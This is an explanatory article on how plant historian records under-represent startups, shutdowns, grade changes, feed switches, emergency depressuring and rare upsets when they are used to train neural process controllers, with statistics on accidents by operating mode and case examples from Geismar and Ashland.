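# Plant operating regimes missing from the data used to train neural process controllers

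## Plant historians, learned controllers and operating regimes

Continuous process plants, such as refineries, ammonia units and polymer lines, turn feed into product around the clock, often for years between planned stops. Automatic controllers make most of the adjustments that keep temperatures, pressures, levels and flows at their targets. Engineers have long proposed using neural networks, which are functions with many adjustable numbers that training fits to data, for some of this control. The training data usually come from the plant's own stored records, which mostly cover steady running. But plants also start up, shut down, change products, switch raw materials and occasionally depressurize quickly in an emergency. A network trained on little or no data from these operations will still produce outputs during them that look like any others.

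### Layers of control

Simple feedback loops form the lowest layer of plant control. A level loop compares the measured level in a vessel with its target, the set-point, and moves a valve to reduce the difference, or error. Most loops use a PID rule, which reacts to the size of the error, its accumulation over time and its rate of change. *Machine Learning for Process Control of (Bio)Chemical Processes* (Himmel, Matschek and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual layers above these loops. The loops act within seconds. A supervisory layer, often a model predictive controller, uses a longer time horizon and adjusts the loops' set-points. Above that, an optimiser calculates the most profitable operating point every few hours or days. It uses a steady-state model of the plant, so its calculation leaves out startups and other transitions.

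Operators work at every layer of the control system. They can put a loop in manual and move its valve themselves, and they do this most often when the plant is furthest from normal operation.

The safety instrumented system does not optimise the process but opens or closes its valves when a measurement crosses a fixed limit, regardless of what the normal controllers are doing. *Guidelines for Process Safety During the Transient Operating Mode*, from the Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS) of the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), defines such a system as a "separate and independent" set of sensors, logic and final elements (usually valves) with a specified level of reliability.

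### What the historian holds

A plant historian is a database that stores time-stamped measurements, set-points, valve positions and controller modes. MITRE's *Data Historian* also lists events, alerts and alarms among its contents. Lydon, in *Process Plant Historians Deliver Insights and Improve Operations*, traces the historian to pen-and-paper chart recorders and says it spread through process plants in the 1980s. One temperature sensor sampled every half second produces more than 63 million values a year, so historians often compress runs of unchanged values, and plants commonly filter out noise before storage.

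Set-points, valve positions and modes matter as much as measurements for training a controller, because they record the actions. The mode also shows whether a control loop or a person moved the valve. The reason for the move is usually missing. If an operator cuts the feed because a pump sounds wrong, the flow trend shows a step, but the reason may be noted only in a paper log, if at all.

Old records may also no longer match the plant. Himmel and colleagues write that this happens because engineers modify the design, equipment fouls and ages, and the operating regime changes.

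### Three kinds of learned controller

A learned controller is one whose rule for choosing actions, or whose model of the plant, is a neural network or another function fitted to data. The idea is more than thirty years old. *Historical database training method for neural networks*, a patent originally owned by DuPont, belongs to a family first published in 1992 and 1993. The method looks up a laboratory result in the historian, uses its timestamp to find sensor readings from a matching time, and trains the network on the pair. The patent proposes using the trained network for measurement, supervisory control and regulatory control (the basic loops). One version keeps a buffer of recent examples and drops the oldest as each new one arrives, so a long enough period of ordinary operation will remove the last startup from the buffer.

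Current work uses such networks in three ways, and they go wrong differently.

The most conservative is the plant model. The controller remains a predictive controller, and the network only supplies its forecast. Leaving out some detail from Himmel and colleagues' version, the controller solves at every time step

$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}} \; \sum_{l=1}^{N} \left( \|\hat{x}_l - x_s\| + \|u_{l-1} - u_s\| \right) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat{x}_{l+1} = F(\hat{x}_l, u_l)$$

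together with limits on the states and actions. Here $\hat{x}_l$ is the predicted plant state $l$ steps ahead, $u_l$ is the action at that step (valve positions or loop set-points), and $x_s$ and $u_s$ are their targets. The two distances carry weights that the engineer chooses. The function $F$ is the model, and the network takes the place of all or part of it. The controller applies only the first action, $u_0$, then measures the plant and solves the problem again. If $F$ is wrong, the limits remain in the problem, but the controller is now checking a false forecast against them.

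A policy is a function $u = \pi(x)$ that computes the action from the current state in one pass, without a forecast. Engineers can fit it to copy the operators or use reinforcement learning, which adjusts the policy to maximize long-run reward (for example, on-specification product minus energy). Offline reinforcement learning trains the policy only on stored records, without trying any actions on the plant. The actions in those records came from whatever mixture of manual operation and supervisory control was in force at the time.

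The remaining kind learns a value function, $Q(x,u)$. This estimates the total future reward from taking action $u$ in state $x$ and acting well afterwards. The controller then searches for the action with the highest estimate:

$$u^{\star} = \arg\max_{u} Q(x,u)$$

*HOFLON* (Durkin, Stolte and Mercangöz, 2025) uses this arrangement for startups and grade changes, partly because an explicit search lets the engineer add constraints and penalties. *Uncertainty-Aware Hybrid Offline Reinforcement Learning with Online Action Selection* (2026) also selects actions online, but its value function is a Gaussian process, a statistical model that can return an error bar with each estimate. A bare search picks the action with the highest estimated value, which may simply be the largest overestimate where the data run out. As Durkin and colleagues point out, a policy trained against the same value function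 can learn the same error. Its choices are also even harder to inspect at run time.

Any of the three can be used at the supervisory layer and, in principle, at lower layers. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance from the US cybersecurity agency and eight partner bodies, urges caution with AI that directly influences control because "problems can escalate before operators become aware of them". It also says that safety-related edge cases are hard to capture in industrial data.

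### The operating regimes

An operating regime is a distinct way of running the plant, with its own equipment line-up, dynamics and procedure. Steady running on one grade is a regime, as are the six below. Startups and shutdowns are the main part of what the industry calls transient operation, the time a plant spends moving between operating states.

Startup takes a unit from rest to steady production. In a polymerisation reactor, the jacket around the vessel has to supply heat before the reaction takes hold, and adding a little more cold monomer (the raw material of the polymer) lowers the temperature. Once the reaction is under way, the jacket has to remove heat, and adding a little more monomer can raise the temperature because it feeds the reaction. A network fitted only to data from steady production learns only this later relationship between monomer and temperature.

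CCPS defines a shutdown as the process that brings an operating plant to a safe, non-operating mode. Reversing the startup steps is not enough, because a reactor full of active catalyst and monomer keeps producing heat after the feed stops. Operators have to stop the reaction, empty the vessel and purge it.

A grade change moves the plant from one product specification to another using the same valves and vessels. The recipe changes, including the temperature, the feed ratios and perhaps the amount of hydrogen, which limits the length of the polymer chains. Everything made during the change is off-specification, so a faster change saves money. Durkin and colleagues note that operators sometimes push set-points past their final values to speed up the change, at the risk of violating a constraint.

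A feed switch can be the hardest regime change to see in the trends. When a refinery takes a new crude, or a polymer plant switches to a supplier whose monomer contains slightly more of a catalyst poison, temperatures and flows may barely move at first, but the same valve movement now produces a different result.

Emergency depressuring quickly releases a unit's pressure, usually to a flare, to prevent a rupture or limit a leak or fire. Liquid that was stable under pressure starts to boil, and the boiling chills the vessel, sometimes enough to make ordinary steel brittle.

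Rare upsets are the only regime that plants never enter by choice. An upset can be defined as what AIChE's glossary calls an *abnormal situation*, a disturbance with which the basic process control system cannot cope. Examples include loss of cooling water, a compressor trip and a valve stuck open. An upset may call for depressuring, but most end well before that point.

| Regime | Valve line-up | Phases present | Direction and speed | Who is in control |
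|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady running | Normal | As designed, at near-constant levels | Small swings about the set-points | Loops and supervisory control |
| Startup | Bypasses, recycles and vents open, then close in sequence | Inert gas, then liquid, then reacting mixture | Up from rest, over hours or days | Operators, who hand loops over to automatic one by one |
| Shutdown | Feeds close, drains and purges open | Reacting mixture, then residues and inert gas | Down to rest, over hours | Operators following a procedure |
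| Grade change | Normal | As in steady running | From one recipe to another, over hours | Operators or supervisory control |
| Feed switch | Normal downstream of the feed tanks | Usually the same, in new proportions | Little visible movement, altered response | Loops and supervisory control |
| Emergency depressuring | Feeds shut, valve to flare open | Liquid flashing to vapour | Pressure falling steeply, over minutes | Safety instrumented system, or an operator's push-button |
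| Rare upset | Nominally normal, with something failed or stuck | Sometimes a phase in the wrong place, such as liquid in a gas line | Unplanned, over seconds to hours | Loops, then operators, then the safety instrumented system |

The last column shows a problem for anyone training a controller: people or the safety system took most of the recorded actions in the regimes where the physics differs most from steady running. Durkin and colleagues say that only a few expert operators handle startups and grade changes, that many of them are retiring, and that their know-how is hard to write down.

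### HAZOP and the meaning of a deviation

The process industries already use hazard and operability (HAZOP) studies to examine what happens when a plant deviates from its intended operation. The international standard for these studies is the International Electrotechnical Commission's *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2016). A team of specialists, with a trained leader and preferably a recorder, divides the plant into parts and states the design intent of each one. For a reactor's cooling jacket, the intent might be a flow of water within a certain range. The team then applies guide words to each property of the part. Applied to flow, "no" means no flow, "less" means too little, and "reverse" means flow in the wrong direction, which may or may not be credible. For each credible deviation, the team identifies and records causes (a tripped pump, a closed valve), consequences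 (a runaway reaction) and existing safeguards.

IEC allows a part to be a step in an operating sequence as well as a piece of equipment, and it supplies guide words for time and order: early, late, before and after. A team applying "before" to a startup would ask what happens if catalyst is added before the cooling water is running.

IEC defines a deviation relative to design intent. CCPS defines it more concretely as any process condition that breaches design limits or safe operating limits, or departs from standard operating procedures. A plant can document and audit each of these limits and procedures. Design limits come from the equipment and procedures from the people who run it. Safe operating limits are the values of temperature, pressure, level, flow and composition beyond which equipment or people are in danger.

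A learned controller adds another boundary, the training envelope, which is the region of plant states, actions and recent histories that the training data cover well enough to rely on the controller. Measuring "well enough" is itself a problem. The envelope does not match anything in the CCPS definition. Ten hours into a routine startup, every temperature may be within its limits and every step may follow the procedure, so there is no deviation under that definition, yet the plant may be in a state that the training data do not contain. Conversely, if a vessel has overfilled every few weeks for years, the historian's data cover overfilling thoroughly, but overfilling is still dangerous.

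The boundaries of the operating window and the training envelope also move for different reasons. AIChE's *CCPS Process Safety Glossary* describes an operating window as the parameters, including upper and lower limits and run time, under which equipment can function without failure. That window depends on the equipment and its contents, while the training envelope depends on a data set, so an engineer can shift the envelope by retraining the network on different years of data without changing anything in the plant.

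The research literature sometimes conflates the operating range covered by the data with the range that is safe. Durkin and colleagues write of a "safe operating envelope defined by the data", which is accurate only if all the logged operation was safe. A plant can also leave the region where its controller is trustworthy without anything happening that its hazard study would class as a deviation.

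### An invented plant

The example used in later arguments is an invented plant, a continuous polymerisation reactor that makes two grades of polymer, A and B. Its historian holds five years of one-minute records, or about 2.6 million rows, and the engineers want to train a controller on them.

Those five years contain 60 grade changes, four feed switches, two startups, one planned shutdown and one emergency depressuring. There are only two grades, so the grade changes alternate in direction, with about 30 each way. The startups lasted 72 hours each and together fill 8,640 rows, while the depressuring lasted 15 minutes and fills 15 rows.

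## Why startups, shutdowns and upsets are thin in plant records

A continuous plant loses production during every startup or shutdown, so its owners try to have as few as possible. The events that do happen lose detail when they are recorded in the historian, and engineers then remove some of their rows when preparing the training data. *Data Quality Over Quantity* (Siang, Elnawawi and colleagues, 2022), a guide by refinery and university engineers, repeats an old description of process records as "data-rich but information-poor".

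### Share of time and number of events

Few published audits report how much time real plants spend in each state. One is *Beware of the state*, an article by Tan, Hollender and colleagues from the automation company ABB. Their software sorted a plant's unlabelled records into four states and classed the plant as running about 65% of the time and not running about 20%, which leaves roughly 15% for startup and shutdown. They also counted the moves between states and found one startup that went straight back to "not running", which may have been a failed attempt.

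In *Topological Data Analysis for High-Dimensional Dynamic Process Monitoring*, Mukherjee, Soderstrom and colleagues (2026) analysed 63 days of historian data from an olefins plant, which cracks hydrocarbons into ethylene and propylene. The data had 56 variables and one row a minute. One shutdown lasted 19,570 minutes and the startup after it 16,499, so together they account for 40% of the rows.

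The startup makes up as much as 18% of the rows because the record covers an unusual window, 63 days around one long stop. If the plant had then run for four years without stopping, that share would have dropped to under 1%, with the same single startup in the record.

The share of time spent in a regime is therefore a poor measure of how well a data set covers it. The share depends on the dates the data set spans, and it does not show how many separate events occurred or how much they differed. An audit of recorded states also omits any state the plant never entered. ABB's figures are also weak because they come from an unnamed plant, in an article promoting the software that produced them.

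*3W Dataset 2.0.0* (Vargas, Melo Junior and colleagues, 2025) describes real records from 42 offshore wells, collected between 2011 and 2023 and published by the Brazilian oil company Petrobras. They include 594 records of normal operation, but only six of a sudden blockage in the production valve and four of an abrupt rise in water and sediment. Petrobras added simulated records to supplement them. Experts selected the real records, so the counts don't measure how often each event occurs, and a well is simpler than a refinery.

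### Why events count for more than rows

In the invented polymer plant, the two startups fill 8,640 of the 2,628,000 rows, or 0.33%. Because each row is nearly a copy of the one before, the startups provide far fewer than 8,640 independent examples. Each startup had one catalyst batch, one crew and one order of steps, so the data contain only two independent samples of each.

Suppose that some upset, say a runaway while operators were adding catalyst, happened in neither startup. If its chance per startup is $p$, and the startups are independent and alike, the chance of $n$ startups without it is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

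$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

With any larger $p$, a clean record would have been less than 5% likely.

| Events without the upset ($n$) | 95% upper bound on its chance per event | Events of this number in the invented plant |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | Planned shutdown; emergency depressuring |
| 2 | 78% | Startups |
| 4 | 53% | Feed switches |
| 30 | 9.5% | Grade changes in one direction |
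| 100 | 3.0% | None |
| 299 | 1.0% | None |

Two startups without an upset are compatible with a 75% chance of an upset at each startup. No engineer would believe the chance is that high, but the reasons come from chemistry and from other plants, and the training data contain neither. Lowering the 95% upper confidence bound on that chance to 1% would take 299 clean startups, or about 750 years at the plant's present rate.

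Counting rows of data instead of startups does not lower this bound. If the upset is equally likely in every minute of a startup, the 8,640 clean minutes give an upper bound of $1 - 0.05^{1/8640}$, or about 0.035% a minute. A startup lasts 4,320 minutes, so the bound on the chance of at least one upset during a startup is $1 - 0.05^{4320/8640}$, which is again 78%. Recording every second would multiply the rows by sixty and leave the 78% unchanged.

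Rare events also have little influence on training, because the usual procedure minimises the average error over all rows. The 15 rows of the depressuring make up 0.0006% of the data. If the network's squared error on those rows were a hundred times its error elsewhere, the average would rise by only about 0.06%, too little to notice. *Subspace Identification with Multiple Data Records* (2017), on fitting models to archived data, warns that a single very large record "swamps the informative data with the under-informative". Engineers can give the rare rows more weight in training, which makes the network fit the two recorded startups more closely but adds no new examples.

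The formula also takes for granted that the events were alike and that the historian would have shown the upset. Often neither is true.

### Manual control and instruments off their range

Operators handle most startups, shutdowns and grade changes themselves, so a policy that copies the supervisory controller has almost no examples from these periods. According to ABB's *Workflow mining of operator audit trails*, historians usually keep the operators' actions in an event log. An engineer who exports only the measurement trends will not know which moves operators made.

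Manual operation can also produce useful data. *An Algorithm for Finding Process Identification Intervals from Normal Operating Data* (Bittencourt, Isaksson and colleagues, 2015) searches historian data for periods from which an engineer could fit a model of a control loop. It looks for periods when the loop is in automatic with enough set-point changes, or in manual with an operator moving the valve enough. Startups contain plenty of this manual valve movement, so their data may be useful for fitting a plant model but nearly useless for training a policy that copies automatic control. However, the method assumes that a single linear model describes the loop, and during a startup the loop's behaviour changes while the operator is moving the valve.

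Instruments also limit what plants record during startups, shutdowns and upsets, because engineers choose them for normal running. In *Data Historians*, a round-up of answers from control engineers, McMillan (2026) recommends making each instrument's span as small as possible, since the error of most instruments is a percentage of span. This is sound advice for steady control, but a transmitter with a range of 60 to 100 °C will read 60 °C for most of a cold start. Thebelt, Wiebe and colleagues (2022), in *Maximizing information from chemical engineering data sets*, note that values outside a sensor's range can go missing or become inaccurate, and that instruments may not measure reliably during quick transitions. Operators also bypass some instruments and trips at startup. For example, a low-flow trip could otherwise stop a pump before it establishes flow.

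Readings may also freeze. Vargas and colleagues count 6,095 frozen variables in the 3W data, all from real records. That is between five and six of the 27 variables in an average real record. Some of these readings may be constant because a valve did not move.

A single bad reading can cause a whole row of plant data to be discarded. *Method and Apparatus for Preprocessing Input Data to a Neural Network* (1994), a patent application for training networks on plant data, gives the example of a network with ten inputs and ten outputs in which one value is missing from half of the training rows. Conventional methods discarded that half of the data, although more than 90% of the information in those rows remained. According to the application, this can leave areas of the input space uncovered. It proposes filling the gaps by interpolation or extrapolation. These estimates are reasonable when a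 sensor drops out for a minute, but much less so when it stays off-scale for two days during a startup.

### What sampling and compression remove

George Buckbee, one of the engineers whose answers McMillan collected, says many plants still record data once a minute by default, which he considers too slow for studying process dynamics. If a historian takes a snapshot every $T$ seconds, an event lasting $d$ seconds, where $d < T$, has a $d/T$ chance of appearing in the record. With one snapshot a minute, a relief valve that lifts for 20 seconds has a two-in-three chance of going unrecorded.

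Slow equipment causes a different error. McMillan has seen large valves take more than 100 seconds to open or close fully. A historian that stores only the command will show such a valve as open from the moment the operator presses the button. In a 15-minute depressuring, the recorded valve position would be wrong for more than a tenth of the event.

Historians also compress data, usually by the swinging-door method, which stores only the points needed to redraw a trend as a chain of straight lines. Thornhill, Choudhury and Shah (2004), in *The impact of compression on data-driven process analyses*, describe how it works:

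1. The algorithm starts from the last stored value and places one pivot a distance $\Delta$ above it and another the same distance below.
2. As new values arrive, it draws a line from each pivot so that the two lines, or doors, enclose every value since the stored one.
3. When the doors would have to open wider than parallel to take in a new value, the algorithm stores the value just before it and starts again from there.

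When someone later asks for the trend, the historian interpolates between the stored points, as the historian maker AVEVA explains in its documentation.

The compression factor is the size of the original data divided by the size of what the historian keeps. Thornhill and colleagues compressed three flow signals from BP plants by a factor of ten. One signal oscillated with about 20 samples to a cycle, and part of the oscillation vanished because the average straight segment in the compressed data was longer than half a cycle. The variance of the signals also fell. Two signals that had been linear by a standard test no longer were once the factor passed 3. Thornhill and colleagues suggest using only data with a factor of 3 or less, and treating even that with caution. In an archive from Celanese Canada, only five of 21 measurements met that limit, and the most compressed had a factor of at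 least 93.8.

The three BP signals came from steady running, so the experiment does not show what compression does to a startup. The main temperature rise of a startup should survive, because $\Delta$ is a fixed amount in degrees or bar and a large, irregular movement makes the algorithm store more points. Compression will probably lose small movements, such as a slight drift in a flow before an upset. Thornhill and colleagues also warn that it may distort the size of a transient.

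Mark Darby, another of McMillan's engineers, says that heavy compression can make responses appear before the changes that caused them. This is worse than missing data for a network learning what a valve does.

These settings often date from when disks were expensive. According to Control Global, plants may keep ten-second sampling and a 1% compression threshold purely from habit. Many sites have now turned compression off, according to Siang and colleagues, but the older part of a long data set may still be compressed. This matters most for rare events, because an engineer can take steady running from last year's data, but if a plant has started up twice in five years, one of those startups may be recorded only in the older, compressed data.

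### Missing labels and deleted periods

Startups can be hard to count in a historian because the records often don't label them. Buckbee says a historian should contain flags for startup, shutdown and product transition, but that many lack this kind of context. Tan and colleagues report that plants may not document their operating states, or may do so in a format that is hard to use. Mukherjee and colleagues needed annotations from experts at their industrial partner to identify six events in 63 days. At Petrobras, experts label each record, a committee reviews the labels and a curator releases them, yet about 5% of the observations in the 3W data still have no label.

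A fault label can also hide changes of regime. One 3W record is correctly classed as "normal operation" because the well had no fault, but it contains a well closure, a depressurisation and a restart. Version 2.0.0 of the data set added a separate label for the well's operating state, which distinguishes these events.

Software can do part of this work. *CLaP* (2025) defines the general task as recovering a sequence of states from a time series. A program cuts the series where its behaviour changes and gives similar segments the same label. *Adaptive process monitoring for multimode industrial processes through machine learning* does this for industrial plants without knowing the number of operating modes in advance. Louw, Schulze-Hulbe and Bradshaw (2026), in *A process optimality graph for prescriptive analytics*, also look for the actions or disturbances that move a plant from one mode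 to another.

Mukherjee and colleagues compared four ways of detecting events on the olefins plant. Three of them, principal component analysis and two kinds of autoencoder, compress the data into a few numbers. These methods detected the shutdown and the startup but missed the smaller events, including a 40-minute period of low temperature in the plant's coldest section. The fourth method, which tracks how the overall shape of the data changes over time, responded to all six kinds of event. But it used day-long windows, and a 15-minute depressuring would fill only 1% of one.

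A regime must also show up in the recorded measurements before software can detect it. ABB's program could separate periods on two different fuels because the historian recorded the flow of each. A change of crude would not show up this way if the new crude arrived through the same pipe as the old one.

Once engineers find the abnormal periods in plant data, they often delete them. *A Multi-Plant Machine Learning Framework for Emission Prediction, Forecasting, and Control* (2026), which deals with cement plants, removes the gaps left by sensor dropouts and shutdowns, including two annual maintenance stops of four weeks each. The remaining data have stable means and variances. This is sensible for forecasting the emissions of a running plant. Darby likewise recommends fitting a model only after cutting periods with loops in the wrong mode, valves fully open or fully shut, or large upsets.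 The same cuts would remove most of a startup from a learned controller's training data.

Automatic filters can remove startup data without anyone deciding to remove it. A common rule discards any value more than three standard deviations from the mean. Suppose the invented reactor runs at 80 °C with a standard deviation of 1 °C, and warms steadily from 20 °C to 80 °C during each of its two startups. The startup rows raise the overall standard deviation to about 2.2 °C, so the rule discards everything below about 73 °C, which is nearly nine-tenths of the startup data.

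Siang and colleagues caution that the three-sigma rule may not work when a plant has several modes of operation. They also warn that an engineer who removes shutdowns by deleting every row with a feed rate below some threshold may also delete brief drops in feed that were signs of an upset. They tell engineers to discard values outside the normal operating range, but add that the right range depends on the purpose and that a dynamic model needs transient data.

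### What feedback control hides

Even records of steady running cover few conditions, despite having millions of rows. A good temperature controller moves the cooling valve to keep the temperature flat, so the records contain many valve positions but almost no change in temperature. Ten variables that can each be low, normal or high have 59,049 possible combinations, and a well-controlled plant spends nearly all its time in a few of them. Thebelt and colleagues call such data "low variance, high volume" and point out that better control makes the problem worse, because a controller that rejects disturbances quickly leaves fewer unsteady samples.

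Feedback can also reverse the apparent relationship between two variables. Siang and colleagues retell an example from a distillation column, where returning more condensed liquid to the top of the column, as reflux, makes the top product purer. The controller and the operators raise the reflux whenever purity falls, so high reflux and low purity occur together in the records. A network trained on those records could learn that reflux makes the product less pure. Its forecasts might look fine while the old controller kept running, but the error would become dangerous once the network set the reflux.

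Bittencourt and colleagues set out the theory for linear models. If the set-point never changes and only random disturbances move the plant, the data suffice to identify the model only when the controller is complex enough relative to the model. An ordinary PID controller usually is not, so another year of data from the same operation would not help identify the model.

Michael Taube, a control consultant who appears in McMillan's *Ask the Automation Pros*, argues that machine learning needs uncompressed, fast data with lots of anomalies to find the "edge of the cliff", and that anyone promising years of training data from a long-term historian "should be shown the door". This is too strong for single loops. Bittencourt and colleagues searched three years of data from about 200 loops and found every interval in which engineers were known to have run an experiment, as well as many other useful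 ones. But an interval that is good enough for tuning one loop may contain little information about a startup, in which dozens of loops change together.

Useful intervals may also cover only a narrow operating range. *A Bird's Eye View of Nonlinear System Identification* (2019) describes fitting a model to an oil well using only historical data. The well had been in steady state most of the time, and searching for useful transients by hand was slow and tedious. In the chosen interval, downhole pressure was roughly 75 to 80 kgf/cm². Immediately afterwards, the well ran for 34 days at around 85 kgf/cm², where its steady-state behaviour was quite different.

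### Old events from a different plant

Older historian records can supply more startups, but they may no longer reflect how the plant behaves. Russ Rhinehart, also in *Ask the Automation Pros*, explains that new piping changes the delays between variables, and a different tank level changes how quickly a mixture responds. Regenerated catalyst, cleaned heat exchangers and new raw materials can also make old data irrelevant.

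GE Vernova's *Overview on extracting data from a plant historian*, a set of instructions for training a model with the company's software, tells users to include as much of the operating range as possible but to avoid data that are too old or that predate a major modification. Both instructions are easy to follow for steady running, but they conflict for startups because the only other example may be four years old. If the invented plant changed its catalyst between its two startups, only the later one describes the present plant, and the upper bound on the probability of an unseen upset rises from 78% to 95%.

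A new controller can also make old data unsuitable. *The Milieu, Science & Logic of Feedback Control* (2025) describes a sugar mill where a change of controller altered the closed-loop data so much that engineers needed new data. Replacing a conventional controller with a learned one is also such a change, so the training data start to go out of date as soon as the learned controller is in use.

### Which regimes lose most

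The mechanisms do not affect every regime equally.

| Regime | Mechanisms that do most damage |
|---|---|
| Startup | Few events; manual control; instruments off their range; changes to catalyst and equipment since the last one |
| Shutdown | Few events; filters that delete periods of low feed |
| Grade change | Few routes between grades; missing labels |
| Feed switch | Missing labels; feedback control that hides the altered response |
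| Emergency depressuring | Very few events or none; slow sampling; instruments off their range |
| Rare upset | Often no events at all; deletion as outliers; compression of the early signs |

Grade changes can be thinly recorded too, even though the invented plant has 60 of them. Durkin and colleagues describe a transition as having a definable initial condition and a conclusive final state, so going from A to B is a different task from going from B to A. A plant with $k$ grades has $k(k-1)$ possible routes. With two grades, 60 changes give about 30 examples of each route. With ten grades there are 90 routes, so 60 changes could not cover them all even once. In practice they would cover far fewer than 60, since schedulers tend to run grades in a regular sequence that keeps each step small. An urgent order that forces a jump across that sequence would put the controller on a route with no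 data.

The control loops in the hypothetical plant compensate for new feed material, so the four feed switches may be impossible to find without the purchasing records. The network then trains on the data as if the plant behaved the same way before and after each switch.

For emergency depressuring, 15 rows is a high estimate. Some historians save space by keeping only long-term averages of older data. With hourly averages, the whole event would make up a quarter of one row, averaged with 45 minutes of other data. Many plants will have no emergency depressuring in five years of records, so a higher sampling rate or more careful labelling would make no difference for them.

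## How hazard analysts find the regimes a data set lacks

Startups often make up less than 1% of a continuous plant's records but account for a large share of the process industries' worst accidents. Hazard analysts were therefore listing and reviewing the ways a plant can run long before anyone wanted to train a controller on its recorded data. They draw their lists from regulations, procedures, accident files and operators, so the lists can include regimes that never appear in a particular plant's data.

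### Accidents by operating mode

The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) is a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents. Its digest on startups and shutdowns cites two figures from outside the board's own investigations: process safety incidents happen five times more often during startup than during normal operation, and half of the incidents in refining happen during startups, shutdowns and other infrequent events.

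The "five times" figure comes from a 1995 CCPS book, which cites the 1992 edition of a series on large property losses by the insurance broker Marsh & McLennan. *Analysis Shows Process Industry Accident Losses Rising* (Krembs and Connolly, 1990) describes an earlier edition. Of the 150 largest losses in the thirty years to January 1989, 36 (24%) happened outside normal operation, meaning during startup, shutdown, turnarounds (planned maintenance stops) or maintenance on a running plant. If plants spent 6% of their time in those states, the loss rate would be about five times the normal rate, so the figure is plausible. But CSB also writes that a majority of incidents happen during startup, which is inconsistent with that figure. At five times the normal rate, startups would produce most of the incidents only if they took up more than a sixth of the plant's time.

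The "half" comes from a magazine article that the digest describes as a 2010 study of the refining industry. In the article, *Tame Your Transient Operations* in Chemical Processing, ExxonMobil engineers Scott Ostrowski and Kelly Keim describe a review method and write that a typical plant spends less than 10% of its time in transient operations but has more than 50% of its incidents then. Their source is a 1998 analysis by the consultant I. M. Duguid of incidents in the oil, chemical and petrochemical industries. That database later grew to 1,000 incidents, and Duguid (2008), in *Analysis of Past Incidents in the Process Industries*, puts 45% of them outside normal operation. The share was 37% before 1970 and has stayed between 42% and 50% since.

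*Necessity of Performing Hazard Evaluations (PHAs) of Non-normal Modes of Operation* (Bridges and Marshall, 2016) gives a higher figure, with 69% of 47 major accidents between 1987 and 2010 happening during non-routine operation. No whole number of accidents out of 47 rounds to 69%, so the figure is probably a sum of rounded percentages. *How to Efficiently Perform the Hazard Evaluation (PHA) Required for Non-Routine Modes* (Bridges and Clark, 2011) gave 66% for what appear to be the same 47 accidents.

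Bridges and Marshall add that most continuous processes are shut down for 5% of the year or less. They conclude that a major accident is 30 to 50 times more likely during startup, shutdown or online maintenance than in normal running. If $f$ is the share of accidents outside normal operation and $t$ the share of time, the ratio of the two accident rates is

$$\frac{f/t}{(1-f)/(1-t)} = \frac{0.69/0.05}{0.31/0.95} \approx 42$$

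The arithmetic is right, but the 5% is a poor match for the 69%. It measures the time a plant stands idle, which differs from the time it spends starting up or shutting down. Online maintenance happens while the plant is running, so accidents during it count towards the 69% while the hours spent on it are missing from the 5%. The ratio depends heavily on both inputs:

| Share of time outside normal operation | Ratio if 24% of accidents happen then | Ratio if 45% do | Ratio if 69% do |
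|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 15 | 40 | 109 |
| 5% | 6 | 16 | 42 |
| 10% | 2.8 | 7.4 | 20 |
| 15% | 1.8 | 4.6 | 13 |

Every entry is above 1, so the direction is reasonably safe. The size could be almost anything from 2 to 100.

The choice of accidents matters too. CSB's *After Katrina* (2005) counts only three startups of continuous equipment (8%) among 38 significant incidents the board had investigated since 1998. Those three incidents killed 22 people. The count leaves out batch startups and maintenance, which the other compilations include in some form.

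In *An Analysis of Common Causes of Major Losses*, the insurance engineers Jarvis and Goddard (2017) classified 100 fires and explosions from 1996 to 2015 that each cost more than $50 million. Their percentages imply that 36 happened in steady running and 64 outside it. Of the 64, 17 happened during maintenance, when a process controller does little. The other 47 happened in operations that a controller might have been running, 30 of them in planned but infrequent operations and 17 in upsets and emergencies. Of those 30, 19 happened during startups and none during planned shutdowns.

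The accident figures show that a startup is a bad time to discover that the training data were sparse, but they can't predict how often a learned controller would fail during one. People ran nearly all of these plants. Operators skip steps, misunderstand each other at shift handover and come to a restart tired after weeks of overtime. A network does none of this, though it makes other mistakes. Some of the losses would have happened whoever was in control, because in eight of the startups the changing conditions exposed a mechanical weakness that had gone unnoticed in steady running.

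### A reboiler at Geismar

On 13 June 2013 a heat exchanger burst at the Williams olefins plant in Geismar, Louisiana, and the explosion and fire killed two people. The US Environmental Protection Agency's alert *Risk of Chemical Accidents During Process Startup* (2021) lists it among startup accidents. Clarke's *The Hazards of Transient Operations* (2022) gives a fuller account.

The exchanger was one of two reboilers, which used hot water to boil liquid from a distillation column. Williams had added valves so that one reboiler could run while the other was isolated for cleaning. Reboiler A had been in service for 16 months, and B was clean and on standby. At some point in those months, propane got into B through a valve that leaked or that somebody opened by mistake. B's closed valves cut it off from the pressure relief system.

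On the morning of the accident the water flow was falling, and a supervisor went out to investigate. The charts show a large increase in flow at 8:33, probably because someone had opened the water valves to B. The trapped propane heated and expanded, and B burst three minutes later.

The plant had no procedure specific to switching reboilers. Its hazard review of the added valves took place after they were installed, used a simple checklist, and apparently did not cover switching. A 2006 review identified the danger of overpressure, but the follow-up actions addressed only the reboiler in service.

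A training set covering the 16 months before the accident would show steady running on reboiler A. The valves were manual, and data historians do not normally record the positions of hand valves. A network trained on those months could have learned that more hot water means more boiling, which was true of A. No row would have shown the effect of hot water on a closed exchanger full of propane. Jarvis and Goddard classify this kind of operation as equipment switching, which accounts for nine of their 100 losses. Analysts can easily leave this regime off a list because the rest of the plant keeps running normally.

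### Bypassed safeguards

Some of the trips and interlocks that engineers can cite as a backstop for a learned controller may be switched off in the regimes with the least data. Bridges and Marshall write that non-routine operation is riskier partly because operators have bypassed many of the safeguards and others are not fully effective.

One of their examples is a heater at Ashland Oil's refinery in Catlettsburg, Kentucky, which operators were relighting after a two-week turnaround. The operators had bypassed safety shutdown features and did not check the firebox for gas. Fuel gas had built up, and when they lit the pilot it exploded, killing one of them. The state regulator cited the company because its hazard review had covered only normal operation.

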